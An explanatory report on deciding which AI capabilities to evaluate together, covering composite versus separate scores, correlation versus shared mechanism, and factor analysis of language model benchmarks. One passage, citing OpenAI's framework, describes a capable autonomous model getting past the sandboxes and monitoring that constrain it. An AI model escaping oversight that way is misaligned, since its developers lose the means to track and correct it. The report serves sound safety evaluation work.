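# Which AI capabilities to evaluate jointly: correlation and causal structure of capability measures

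## Reasons to score capabilities together

A developer that tests a new AI model on coding, cybersecurity and biology can report one combined score or three separate ones. A combined score is easier to compare with last year's model or a competitor's, but separate scores let a reader see when the model has become dangerous in only one field. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, for example, it announced gains in all three fields, as Help Net Security reported in *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Two of the three scores are nearly redundant if these capabilities always improve together. But if the gains merely coincided in this release, a combined score will make it hard to see when a later model improves in some fields and not others.

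Both practices exist. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, describes how it combined thirty-nine published tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides what safeguards a model needs, there is no total. OpenAI sets separate thresholds, called High and Critical, for biological and chemical capability, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the June series, High in cybersecurity, and in September OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in that category. Each rating carries its own duties: at High the safeguards must be in place before release, at Critical already during development. A total over the three categories could not tell OpenAI which safeguards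 to build. (The company has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the thresholds may change.)

Researchers can use two kinds of evidence to decide which results to group together. They can compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on another, or they can change one capability in a single model and see whether the others change too. The two methods sometimes lead to different groupings.

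### Terms

A capability is what a model can do when a tester prompts and equips it properly, which takes work. OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that surrounds a model and gives it tools), but OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as flattering or deceiving a user. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists capabilities and propensities separately. Deception is on both lists, with the ability to deceive counted as a capability and the tendency to use that ability harmfully as a propensity.

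The difference matters for arithmetic as well as for vocabulary. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for the probability that a test-taker solves a task:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of the capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. With a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure, so they multiply two such curves:

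$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Success is now likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ ($A$ rescales the curve so that its peak is 1). If $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the capability formula. One example offers a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option has the highest expected value, \$15, but an overly cautious model takes the \$10 and a reckless one gambles on the \$500.

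Evaluators therefore can't simply add a risk-aversion score to a mathematics score and treat a higher total as better. But leaving propensities out would discard useful information, since Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. Their experiments covered four propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds scoring rubrics for more, so evaluators will increasingly have both kinds of result.

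A measure is a test whose score should reflect a capability or a propensity, and a benchmark is a published measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists ways a score can fail to reflect the capability: the model may have seen the questions in training, the answer key may contain errors, or a trivial rewording may change the result. Evaluators also partly decide where one capability ends and another begins. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of vulnerability research, the search for security flaws in software, which an evaluator could treat as one capability or as a separate capability for each type of flaw.

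A cluster is a set of capabilities or behaviours that someone proposes to evaluate jointly. A composite score is one number computed from several measures. An evaluator can study a cluster without computing a composite score, by reporting a separate result for each capability. Anyone who proposes a cluster should explain why its members belong together. Their scores may correlate, they may depend on the same thing inside the model, or they may contribute to the same risk. Whether a given reason is good enough depends on the purpose of the joint evaluation.

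### Three purposes, and the evidence for each

**Summarising a model.** A composite score is more useful than thirty-nine separate results to someone who wants to know roughly how good a model is, or how fast the field is moving. It is a good summary if a reader could estimate the separate scores from it with small errors. That depends on correlation across models, the degree to which models that score high on one measure also score high on another. Factor analysis, the usual tool here, infers a few unobserved variables from such correlations. Epoch AI checked this for its index and found that the benchmark scores predicted from a model's index value match the actual scores very well. The summary works even if nobody knows why the scores rise together. But it may be inaccurate for atypical models, which matter most to an evaluator looking for danger.

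**Letting one test stand in for another.** Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators substitute cheaper ones. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model its framework covers and uses them as proxies for its capability thresholds. If the results stay below levels the company set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI checks the proxies with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

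OpenAI makes a second, less obvious substitution by using biology tests as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. Its stated reason is that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a sensible reason to test biology first, but it is not evidence that a model weak in biology is also weak in chemistry.

Using one capability's score as a stand-in for another's requires stronger evidence than summarizing scores does. The correlation has to hold for the model under test, which is usually newer than the models used to estimate it. If the developer has deliberately changed one of the two capabilities, say by filtering the training data, the old correlation may no longer apply. The evaluator then has to know whether the two capabilities depend on a shared mechanism, meaning the same component or learned representation inside the model, and whether the developer's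 change affected it.

**Some risks depend on several capabilities at once.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of detailed knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, which is more dangerous when combined with the ability to plan an attack. It notes that the planning might come from a second model. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), several moderate abilities can be enough in a suitable workflow, so it recommends assessing capabilities both individually and in interaction. OpenAI's framework describes a model with strong cyber skills that could also act for long stretches without human direction. Such a model might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI would then lose its means of tracking every other risk.

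The evidence for a cluster of this kind is a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm and by what steps. The capabilities don't have to be correlated. A model with both knowledge of chemistry and skill at persuasion would be a worry even if the two were entirely uncorrelated across models. A threat model can also exclude a capability that correlation would include. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* considers the threat from a malicious software developer inside a company and leaves out general programming skill, since such a person can already program. Across models, programming skill presumably rises along with the hacking skills relevant to this threat. The paper recommends concentrating on capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, cover the hardest part of the work or let the attack grow in scale.

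Averages work badly for this third purpose. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws and produce components of an exploit but could not carry out a complete attack alone, according to Help Net Security. Success on the parts did not mean success on the whole attack, so evaluators have to test the combination itself. Even a side-by-side profile is difficult to build from existing tests. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, criticises the closest earlier work as specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile.

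Risk categories and capabilities do not correspond one to one. The European code requires its signatories to assess four risks in every case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code also names fourteen capabilities as possible sources of risk, and loss of control alone could plausibly involve half a dozen of them, along with several propensities. In 2025 OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It justified separating self-improvement by citing a distinct risk and the need for different tests, neither of which depends on whether the scores correlate.

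### Correlation without a shared mechanism, and the reverse

The University of Texas' *Mistakes in Thinking About Causation* gives the example of primary-school children, whose shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores. Neither affects the other, but both increase with age. Shoe size is still a usable predictor of reading score in a school with all ages mixed, though it should predict almost nothing in a class where every child is eight.

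For language models, the obvious counterpart of age is scale, meaning the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appears to be a proxy for scale.

A small calculation shows why correlations alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose that two scores across a population of models are

$$A = z + u, \qquad B = z + v$$

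where $z$ varies between models with variance 4, and $u$ and $v$ are independent influences with variance 1 each. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, whatever $z$ happens to be. It might be the training budget, which paid for two separate mechanisms, one behind each score. It might equally be the strength of one component that both capabilities use. The table of scores is the same in either case. Now someone damages the mechanism behind $A$ in a finished model. If $z$ was the budget, $A$ falls and $B$ stays where it was. If $z$ was a shared component and the damage hit that component, both fall. Only an intervention, a deliberate change compared with a control, separates the two cases.

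(Even with nobody intervening, 0.8 is less reassuring than it sounds. The share of the variance in $B$ that $A$ accounts for is $0.8^2$, or 64%, which leaves 36% for surprises.)

Epoch AI poses the same problem for real benchmarks by describing two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want models that do everything.

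Conversely, two capabilities can share a mechanism without their scores being correlated, though this case gets less attention. Suppose the shared component $z$ is equally strong in every model in the sample. Its variance is then zero, and so is the correlation, but damage to it would still lower both scores. Reading English is probably an example. If all the models in a comparison read their instructions about equally well, that skill contributes almost nothing to the correlations between their scores, but a model that lost it would fail nearly every test.

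So there are four combinations, and each of them invites its own mistake.

| Scores across models | Inside the model | How this can arise | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Shared mechanism | Both capabilities use a component that is stronger in some models than in others | Dropping one of the two tests for good, although each capability also depends on parts of its own |
| Correlated | Separate mechanisms | Developers with larger budgets improve both | Treating a fix or a safe result on one measure as evidence about the other |
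| Not correlated | Shared mechanism | The shared component is about equally strong in every model compared | Changing one capability and not retesting the other |
| Not correlated | Separate mechanisms | Developers invest in the two independently | Never assessing the pair together, although one attack may need both |

The mistake in the second row is probably the most dangerous, because past data seem to support it. Suppose biology and chemistry scores have risen together for years, and a developer then removes virology papers from its next model's training data. The model scores low on the biology tests. Under a rule that lets biology results stand for chemistry, it passes on both, although removing the papers did not reduce its knowledge of nerve agents.

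## How factor analysis finds clusters in benchmark scores

To find out whether two capabilities rise together, an evaluator usually starts with a table of past results that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Factor analysis infers unobserved factors from such a table. Psychologists developed it for human test scores, and the procedure for language models is the same, with models in place of people.

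An invented example can carry the whole procedure. Suppose an evaluator gives 101 models two coding tests, C1 and C2, and two biology tests, B1 and B2. (The odd number keeps some later arithmetic simple.)

### From scores to correlations

Tests differ in difficulty and spread, so the evaluator first standardises each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average on a test is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model that scores 70% gets a standardised score of +1. The correlation between two tests is then roughly the average, over all models, of the product of their standardised scores. In matrix form, with $Z$ for the table of standardised scores and $N$ for the number of models,

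$$R = \frac{Z^{\top} Z}{N-1}$$

Suppose the result is this:

| | C1 | C2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Each test correlates 0.8 with the other test in its field and 0.6 with both tests in the other field. The two pairs are easy to see with four tests, but nineteen tests have 171 correlations between them, which is too many to find clusters in by eye.

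### From correlations to components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across the models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. In the example, every test gets a weight of ½. The variance of that sum is ¼ of the total of the sixteen entries in $R$, or 12/4 = 3.0. This sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of $R$. PCA then repeats the process, each time finding the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as tests.

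| Component | Weights on C1, C2, B1, B2 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 3.0 | 75% |
| Coding minus biology | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 0.6 | 15% |
| C1 minus C2 | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| B1 minus B2 | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.2 | 5% |

The eigenvalues add up to 4 because each standardised test contributes a variance of 1.

A single score based on the first component captures 75% of the variance but leaves out the second component, the difference between a model's coding and biology results, which an evaluator of dangerous capabilities might care about. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the models have coding and biology averages more than one standard deviation apart. Two models can get the same overall score even when one is strong in coding and weak in biology and the other is the reverse.

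### The latent factor model

PCA summarises the table without separating what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. The latent factor model makes that separation. Kearns gives its basic form, which applies to one model at a time:

$$x = Lf + e$$

- $x$ is the list of the model's $p$ observed scores (four in the example).
- $f$ is the list of its $k$ factor scores, its levels on the unobserved factors. There are fewer factors than tests.
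- $L$ is a table with $p$ rows and $k$ columns. The entry $L_{i,j}$ is the loading of test $i$ on factor $j$: how far the score on test $i$ rises, in standard deviations, when factor $j$ rises by one and the other factors stay put.
- $e$ is a list of $p$ errors, the part of each score that the factors do not account for. Luck goes in here, and so do confusing instructions, an awkward answer format, and any skill that only this one test requires.

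Standard factor analysis assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so any correlation between two tests must come from the factors.

Two factors reproduce the correlations in the example exactly. Both coding tests load 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) on a coding factor, both biology tests load 0.89 on a biology factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. Two tests in the same field then correlate at 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.8, and two tests in different fields at 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.6. Each test's factor explains 80% of its variance, and the remaining 20% is error.

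A different pair of factors fits just as well. All four tests load 0.84 on the first factor. On the second, which is uncorrelated with the first, the coding tests load +0.32 and the biology tests −0.32. The correlation is then 0.84² + 0.32² within a field and 0.84² − 0.32² across fields, which again round to 0.8 and 0.6. The first factor is now a general factor, one on which all or nearly all measures load positively, which the earlier description lacked. Analysts call the move from one description to the other a rotation, and they can't tell from the correlations which is right. So "two clusters, correlated at 0.75" and "one general factor plus a small contrast between coding and biology" are the same finding, and a reader who sees only one of them in a paper may overestimate how much the data have settled.

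PCA is nearly a special case of this model. Kearns shows that it amounts to setting $e$ to zero, which treats all the variance as shared, so any quirk of a test's format affects the capability estimates. In the example, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance, while a single factor in a model with an error term accounts for 67%. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* notes that the two methods often give similar results in practice, but it classes PCA as a descriptive technique and factor analysis as a measurement model.

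### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In an exploratory factor analysis, the analyst estimates every loading in $L$ from the data and then interprets the factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used this method on early language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* because they had no clear theory of what structure to expect. One of them first labelled each task with the human ability it seemed to require, and they used these labels to name the factors. They chose an oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate.

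In a confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst first specifies the number of factors, which tests may load on which factor, and whether factors or errors may correlate (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023, *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*). All other loadings are fixed at zero. The analyst can then test a hypothesis such as "the coding tests do not depend on the biology factor" by comparing the correlations it implies with the observed ones.

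The four tests are enough to fit a confirmatory model with two factors, but too few for an exploratory one. The exploratory model has eleven unknowns (eight loadings, less one for the freedom to rotate, plus four error variances), but the data provide only ten numbers (six correlations and four variances). The confirmatory model has nine unknowns (four loadings, four error variances and the correlation between the factors). An evaluator who already suspects that coding and biology are separate can therefore check this with two tests of each, but one who doesn't suspect it needs more tests to discover it.

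Ideally, the analyst looks for factors in one sample and tests them on another. Goretzko and colleagues reviewed 1,011 confirmatory models from a psychology journal. Researchers had used a new sample for about 70% of them, and for another 24% the articles did not make clear whether they had. A new sample of language models is harder to get than a new sample of students. The analyst may have to wait for the next generation of models, which developers may build differently.

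### How many factors to keep

The oldest common rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep the factors with eigenvalues above 1. A standardised test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test. In the example, only the first eigenvalue is above 1, so the rule gives one factor, even though the example was built to contain two pairs.

*Risky Business* criticises the cutoff for keeping a factor just above it while discarding one just below. It also reports that one statistician proposed lowering the cutoff to 0.7 for PCA, which would still exclude the 0.6 in the example.

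More often, the rule keeps too many factors. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that in a finite sample even unrelated tests show small chance correlations, which push some eigenvalues above 1. Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, with no factors in them, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second, and so on, keeping factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed the threshold set by the random ones. Horn used the average random eigenvalue as the threshold, but many analysts now use the 95th percentile, which is stricter. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites simulations in which the method was consistently accurate and about 65% of its errors were overestimates.

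The correction matters most in small samples. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed six benchmarks for which only nine models had complete results. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so he would have kept a second factor under the Kaiser criterion. He then shuffled each column of scores 10,000 times, which removes the correlation between benchmarks but keeps each benchmark's scores the same. The 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in the shuffled data was 1.92, so 1.49 was within the range expected by chance and he kept one factor.

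Parallel analysis doesn't help with the four invented tests. For 22 models and four benchmarks, Krakauer's shuffled tables give a threshold of 1.30 for a second factor. Adding models would lower that threshold only towards 1, because the eigenvalues of unrelated tests all approach 1 as the sample grows, so the example's 0.6 would fail however many models were added. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An empirical Kaiser criterion*, call parallel analysis the current gold standard but found that their own method did much better on scales that are both short and correlated with each other. Their method wouldn't help with the example either, because it too keeps only eigenvalues of at least 1. Zopluoglu and Davenport (2017), in *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment*, argue that eigenvalue methods in general may perform poorly under certain conditions.

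What would help is more tests. If the evaluator has $m$ tests in each field, with the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the second eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_2 = 1 + 0.8(m-1) - 0.6m = 0.2 + 0.2m$$

This gives 0.6 with two tests per field and 1.2 with five, so the Kaiser criterion leads to two factors only in the second case. With five tests, parallel analysis also gives two factors once there are enough models for random eigenvalues to stay below 1.2. The models are the same in both cases, so a finding of "one factor" can mean that the capabilities are hard to tell apart, or only that the evaluator had too few tests of each.

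Analysts can also choose the number of factors by comparing how well factor models with different numbers of factors fit the scores. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. Comparing fits does reveal the two pairs in the example.

### Whether the chosen model fits

A factor model implies a correlation for every pair of tests. The analyst compares these with the observed correlations by computing $\chi^2$, which grows with the mismatch and with the number of AI models in the sample. If the factor model is right, $\chi^2$ should on average equal its degrees of freedom, $df$, which is the number of known values minus the number of unknowns. Exact fit hardly ever holds in real data, as Goretzko and colleagues point out, so a strict test for it is of little use. Researchers report indices of approximate fit instead.

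The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the excess mismatch per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\max\left(\frac{\chi^2 - df}{(N-1)\,df},\, 0\right)}$$

Zero is the best value. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) measure improvement over a baseline in which all the tests are uncorrelated. With $\chi^2_0$ and $df_0$ for that baseline, and leaving out some provisions for extreme cases,

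$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{TLI} = \frac{\chi^2_0/df_0 - \chi^2/df}{\chi^2_0/df_0 - 1}$$

Higher CFI and TLI values indicate better fit, and TLI can exceed 1. By the conventions Kearns collects, a model's fit is acceptable if CFI and TLI are at least 0.90 and RMSEA is at most 0.10, and excellent if CFI and TLI are at least 0.95 and RMSEA is at most 0.06.

The best single factor for the four tests has a loading of 0.82 on each, which implies a correlation of 0.67 for every pair. That is too low for pairs within a field and too high for pairs across fields. With 101 models, $\chi^2$ for this fit is 43.4 on 2 degrees of freedom, against 263.1 on 6 for the baseline. The first two rows of the table below compare the single factor with the two correlated factors. The third row shows the one-factor fit when noisier tests halve all the correlations, to 0.4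 within a field and 0.3 across fields.

| Factor model and data | CFI | TLI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, original tests | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Two correlated factors, original tests | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| One factor, noisier tests | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Both eigenvalue rules recommended a single factor for the original tests, but that factor fails on all three indices. The two kinds of check can therefore disagree about the same matrix, and an analyst who reports only the variance explained by the first component has not done either check.

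The third row is more worrying because the one-factor model now appears to fit well, even though there are still separate coding and biology factors that correlate at 0.75. Goretzko and colleagues warn that poor measures and unhandled missing data can give a badly wrong model good fit values. Benchmarks with contaminated questions or wrong answer keys could therefore make separate capabilities look like one.

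The usual thresholds, CFI near 0.95 and RMSEA near 0.06, come from a simulation study by Hu and Bentler that covered only models with three factors and fifteen items, according to *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner, 2025). The indices also depend on sample size, the size of the loadings and the distribution of the scores, so a threshold that works in that setting may mislead elsewhere. Groskurth and colleagues recommend simulating data that resemble one's own, with and without the error one is worried about, and setting the threshold where it best separates the two cases. No index is best in every setting. In the example, a fourth common index, which averages the differences between implied and observed correlations, is 0.07 for the single factor on the original tests, which passes Hu and Bentler's limit of 0.08.

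### Convergent and discriminant validity

Even if the factor model fits, the tests may not measure what their names suggest. Psychologists check this with two requirements. Convergent validity requires tests of the same capability to correlate with each other, and discriminant validity requires them to correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. Kearns illustrates discriminant validity with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH correlates no better with FrontierMath than with an arbitrary history quiz, the two scores are no evidence for a separate mathematical capability.

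Suppose tests $a$ and $b$ measure the capability behind factor $c$, and test $d$ measures something else. Convergent validity requires the loadings $L_{a,c}$ and $L_{b,c}$ to be positive. Discriminant validity requires $L_{d,c}$ to be smaller than both.

The four invented tests meet both requirements in the two-factor model, but partly by assumption, since the analyst fixed the loadings of the biology tests on the coding factor at zero. In a confirmatory model, the evidence for discriminant validity must therefore come mainly from how well the model fits with those zeros in place and from the correlation between the factors. Here the factors correlate at 0.75, so each accounts for 0.75², or 56%, of the variance in the other, leaving 44% that a single score would miss. If every pair of tests had correlated at 0.8, the two factors would have correlated at 1 and there would have been no reason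 to separate them.

How far below 1 the correlation must be to treat two clusters as separate depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. A correlation of 0.75 may be high enough to merge them for a rough ranking of models, but it would be reckless to use a coding test in place of a biology test at that level.

### Too few models, and models too much alike

The example treated its correlations as exact, but real correlations have sampling error. With 22 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.82, so the evaluator could not rule out a true correlation of 0.8. With 400 models, the interval narrows to between 0.53 and 0.66.

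Burnell and colleagues had to estimate 81 loadings, for three factors on 27 tasks, from only 29 models. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, TLI 0.61, RMSEA 0.26), as they had expected with so small a sample, and they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with little data. Kearns used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, but a leaderboard can contain many near-copies of the same model, which add little information. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models from an earlier version of that leaderboard to 591, mainly to remove redundant ones.

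Even a large and varied collection of models isn't a random sample from a stable population. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes fast as developers compete. The ranges above assume independent draws, so they are probably too narrow for language models. Factors found in one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

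### Missing scores

Developers rarely test every model on every benchmark. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, more than half the cells are empty. The gaps follow a pattern, because old models have no scores on benchmarks that appeared later and developers have stopped reporting new models' scores on old benchmarks. MMLU, a long-running test of general knowledge, has scores for 30 of the 39 models, while IFEval, a test of following instructions, has scores for only four.

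One way to handle missing scores is to keep only the models with complete results. That leaves Krakauer with 22 models for four benchmarks, 19 for five and nine for six. Another is to compute each correlation from all the models that have both scores. The correlations then describe different groups of models, and their matrix may have negative eigenvalues, which would imply an impossible negative variance. Burnell and colleagues dropped several tasks with missing scores, and kept only models that lacked scores on fewer than three of the remaining tasks. Kearns lost only 181 of 4,576 models to missing scores, after checking that the gaps had no visible relation to a model's size, date or overall performance.

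### Saturated benchmarks

Correlation depends on differences between models, and models differ little on a benchmark that nearly all of them pass. Suppose a score is the sum of skill and noise, with noise variance 1. When the models differ widely, with a skill variance of 9, the score correlates at 0.95 with skill. Once the models bunch together near the top and the skill variance falls to 1, the correlation falls to 0.71. The test then seems less related to the others in its cluster, although it still requires the same skill. Krakauer treats a benchmark as no longer separating models once scores exceed 90%. He notes that evaluators therefore keep replacing their tests, which makes factor structures from different years hard to compare.

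Ceilings also make the relationship between skill and score nonlinear, while $x = Lf + e$ is a linear model. As skill increases, percentage scores follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, near the rate expected from guessing. Kearns transformed the scores to straighten this curve before fitting. With no other change to the factor model, RMSEA fell from 0.088 to 0.062.

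### The choice of tests

If the evaluator adds four more coding tests to the example, with the same correlations as before, this choice alone makes the first component, the "overall level", more of a coding score. Every test used to load 0.87 on it, but now the coding tests load 0.90 and the biology tests 0.77.

Krakauer added models to his analysis in order of release. With four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the weights in the first component hardly changed. After he included GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the component by 6.4 degrees. That is a modest shift in a sample of 19, and parallel analysis still supported only one factor, but the shift would not have shown up with the four older benchmarks alone.

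Factor analysis needs at least two tests of a capability to detect it as a separate factor. If the evaluator adds one chemistry test to the four others, any skill specific to chemistry ends up in that test's error term, together with luck and bad formatting. The analysis then can't distinguish a real, separate chemistry skill from noise.

Factor analysis also cannot find a factor for a skill that no test covers. Even if an analysis of the four coding and biology tests fit perfectly, using complete scores from thousands of models, it would have no factor for chemistry or persuasion.

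## Does one general factor explain language model scores?

Factor analyses of real benchmark scores have found one, two or three factors, depending on the study. But in every study, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and a single number accounts for about half or more of the variation between models. Researchers don't yet know whether the rest is noise or includes narrower capabilities that need their own scores.

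A short formula makes the studies easier to compare. Suppose $p$ tests have an average correlation of $\bar r$. An equally weighted sum of the standardised scores then accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\bar r + \frac{1-\bar r}{p}$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most variance, so its share cannot be lower than this. Because of the second term, a general factor looks stronger in a small set of tests. With an average correlation of 0.56, the first component accounts for at least 58% of the variance in 27 tests, but at least 65% in five. It accounts for at least 25% in four tests even if they are uncorrelated.

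### Three factors in 2023, one in 2024

Burnell and colleagues took scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, and many are versions of GPT-3. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. The researchers named these factors reasoning (for example, mathematics and pattern puzzles), comprehension (summarising articles and answering questions about a passage) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). They concluded that the capabilities of language models do not form a single general ability.

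But a general factor also fits these results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so a single component would have accounted for at least 58% of the variance. The three factors are also correlated. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlates at 0.22 with language modelling. One higher-level factor would reproduce all three correlations if its loadings were 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling, although three correlations are too few to test such a model.

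A stronger reason for caution is that the factors may depend on three models with extreme scores. On the reasoning factor, two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and no other model scored above 1.1. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On the language modelling factor, one small OpenAI model scored 4 standard deviations below the average and accounts for more than half of the variance. Burnell and colleagues got nearly the same factors from their Bayesian analysis, but it used the same 29 models, so it cannot show whether the factors would still appear without these three.

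All three of those models had gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, but only eight of the 29 models in the sample had. Across the sample, instruction tuning correlated at +0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. At least part of the three-factor structure may therefore reflect a difference between tuned and untuned models. An analyst who compares only tuned models and drops the next-word tests would be much less likely to find that structure.

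Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models, selecting 591 from a public leaderboard. They chose twelve tests to represent four human abilities (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge) and expected four factors with a general factor above them. This factor model failed because it implied negative error variances for two of the four factors. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.81. A two-factor model fitted little better, with a TLI of 0.87, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

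A bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some also load on a narrower one, finally fitted. The narrower factor combined reading and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and its loadings averaged 0.81, against 0.50 for the narrower factor. The fit indices were 0.98 for CFI and 0.09 for RMSEA.

Ilić and Gignac chose this statistical model after looking at the data. They also let the errors of three pairs of tests correlate, one of them because the fitting software suggested it. They got similar results on samples of 1,599 and 2,415 language models, but those samples came from the same leaderboard and overlap with the 591, so the narrower factor still needs to be tested on new language models.

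The evidence for the general factor is stronger, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Human cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and their general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac attribute the difference partly to their tests being long, and therefore reliable, and partly to the tests covering a narrow range. Nine of the twelve are subsets of MMLU, a knowledge test. The three measures of specialised knowledge correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, so the analysis counts nearly the same test three times.

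### One factor again in 2026

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from the company Artificial Analysis. The researchers used factor analysis rather than PCA, and parallel analysis supported one factor. This factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They think many current benchmarks measure the same thing, which they consider a weakness.

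They therefore built three new tests from instruments that psychologists use on people, and gave them to ten models. The models' average score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. But one version of Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle in which the model completes a grid of pictures, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as evidence of a visual reasoning ability that standard benchmarks often miss. This is weak evidence on its own, because even with all ten models the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The idea is still plausible, because models did worse with pictures than with text on all three new tests. In one memory game, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures and a text description, although the text added no new information.

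Krakauer reports the highest share, with the first component accounting for 90% of the variance in his main set of five benchmarks. These are MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), and nineteen models had scores on all five. Some of this shared variance reflects progress over time, because later models tend to score higher on all five. Release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

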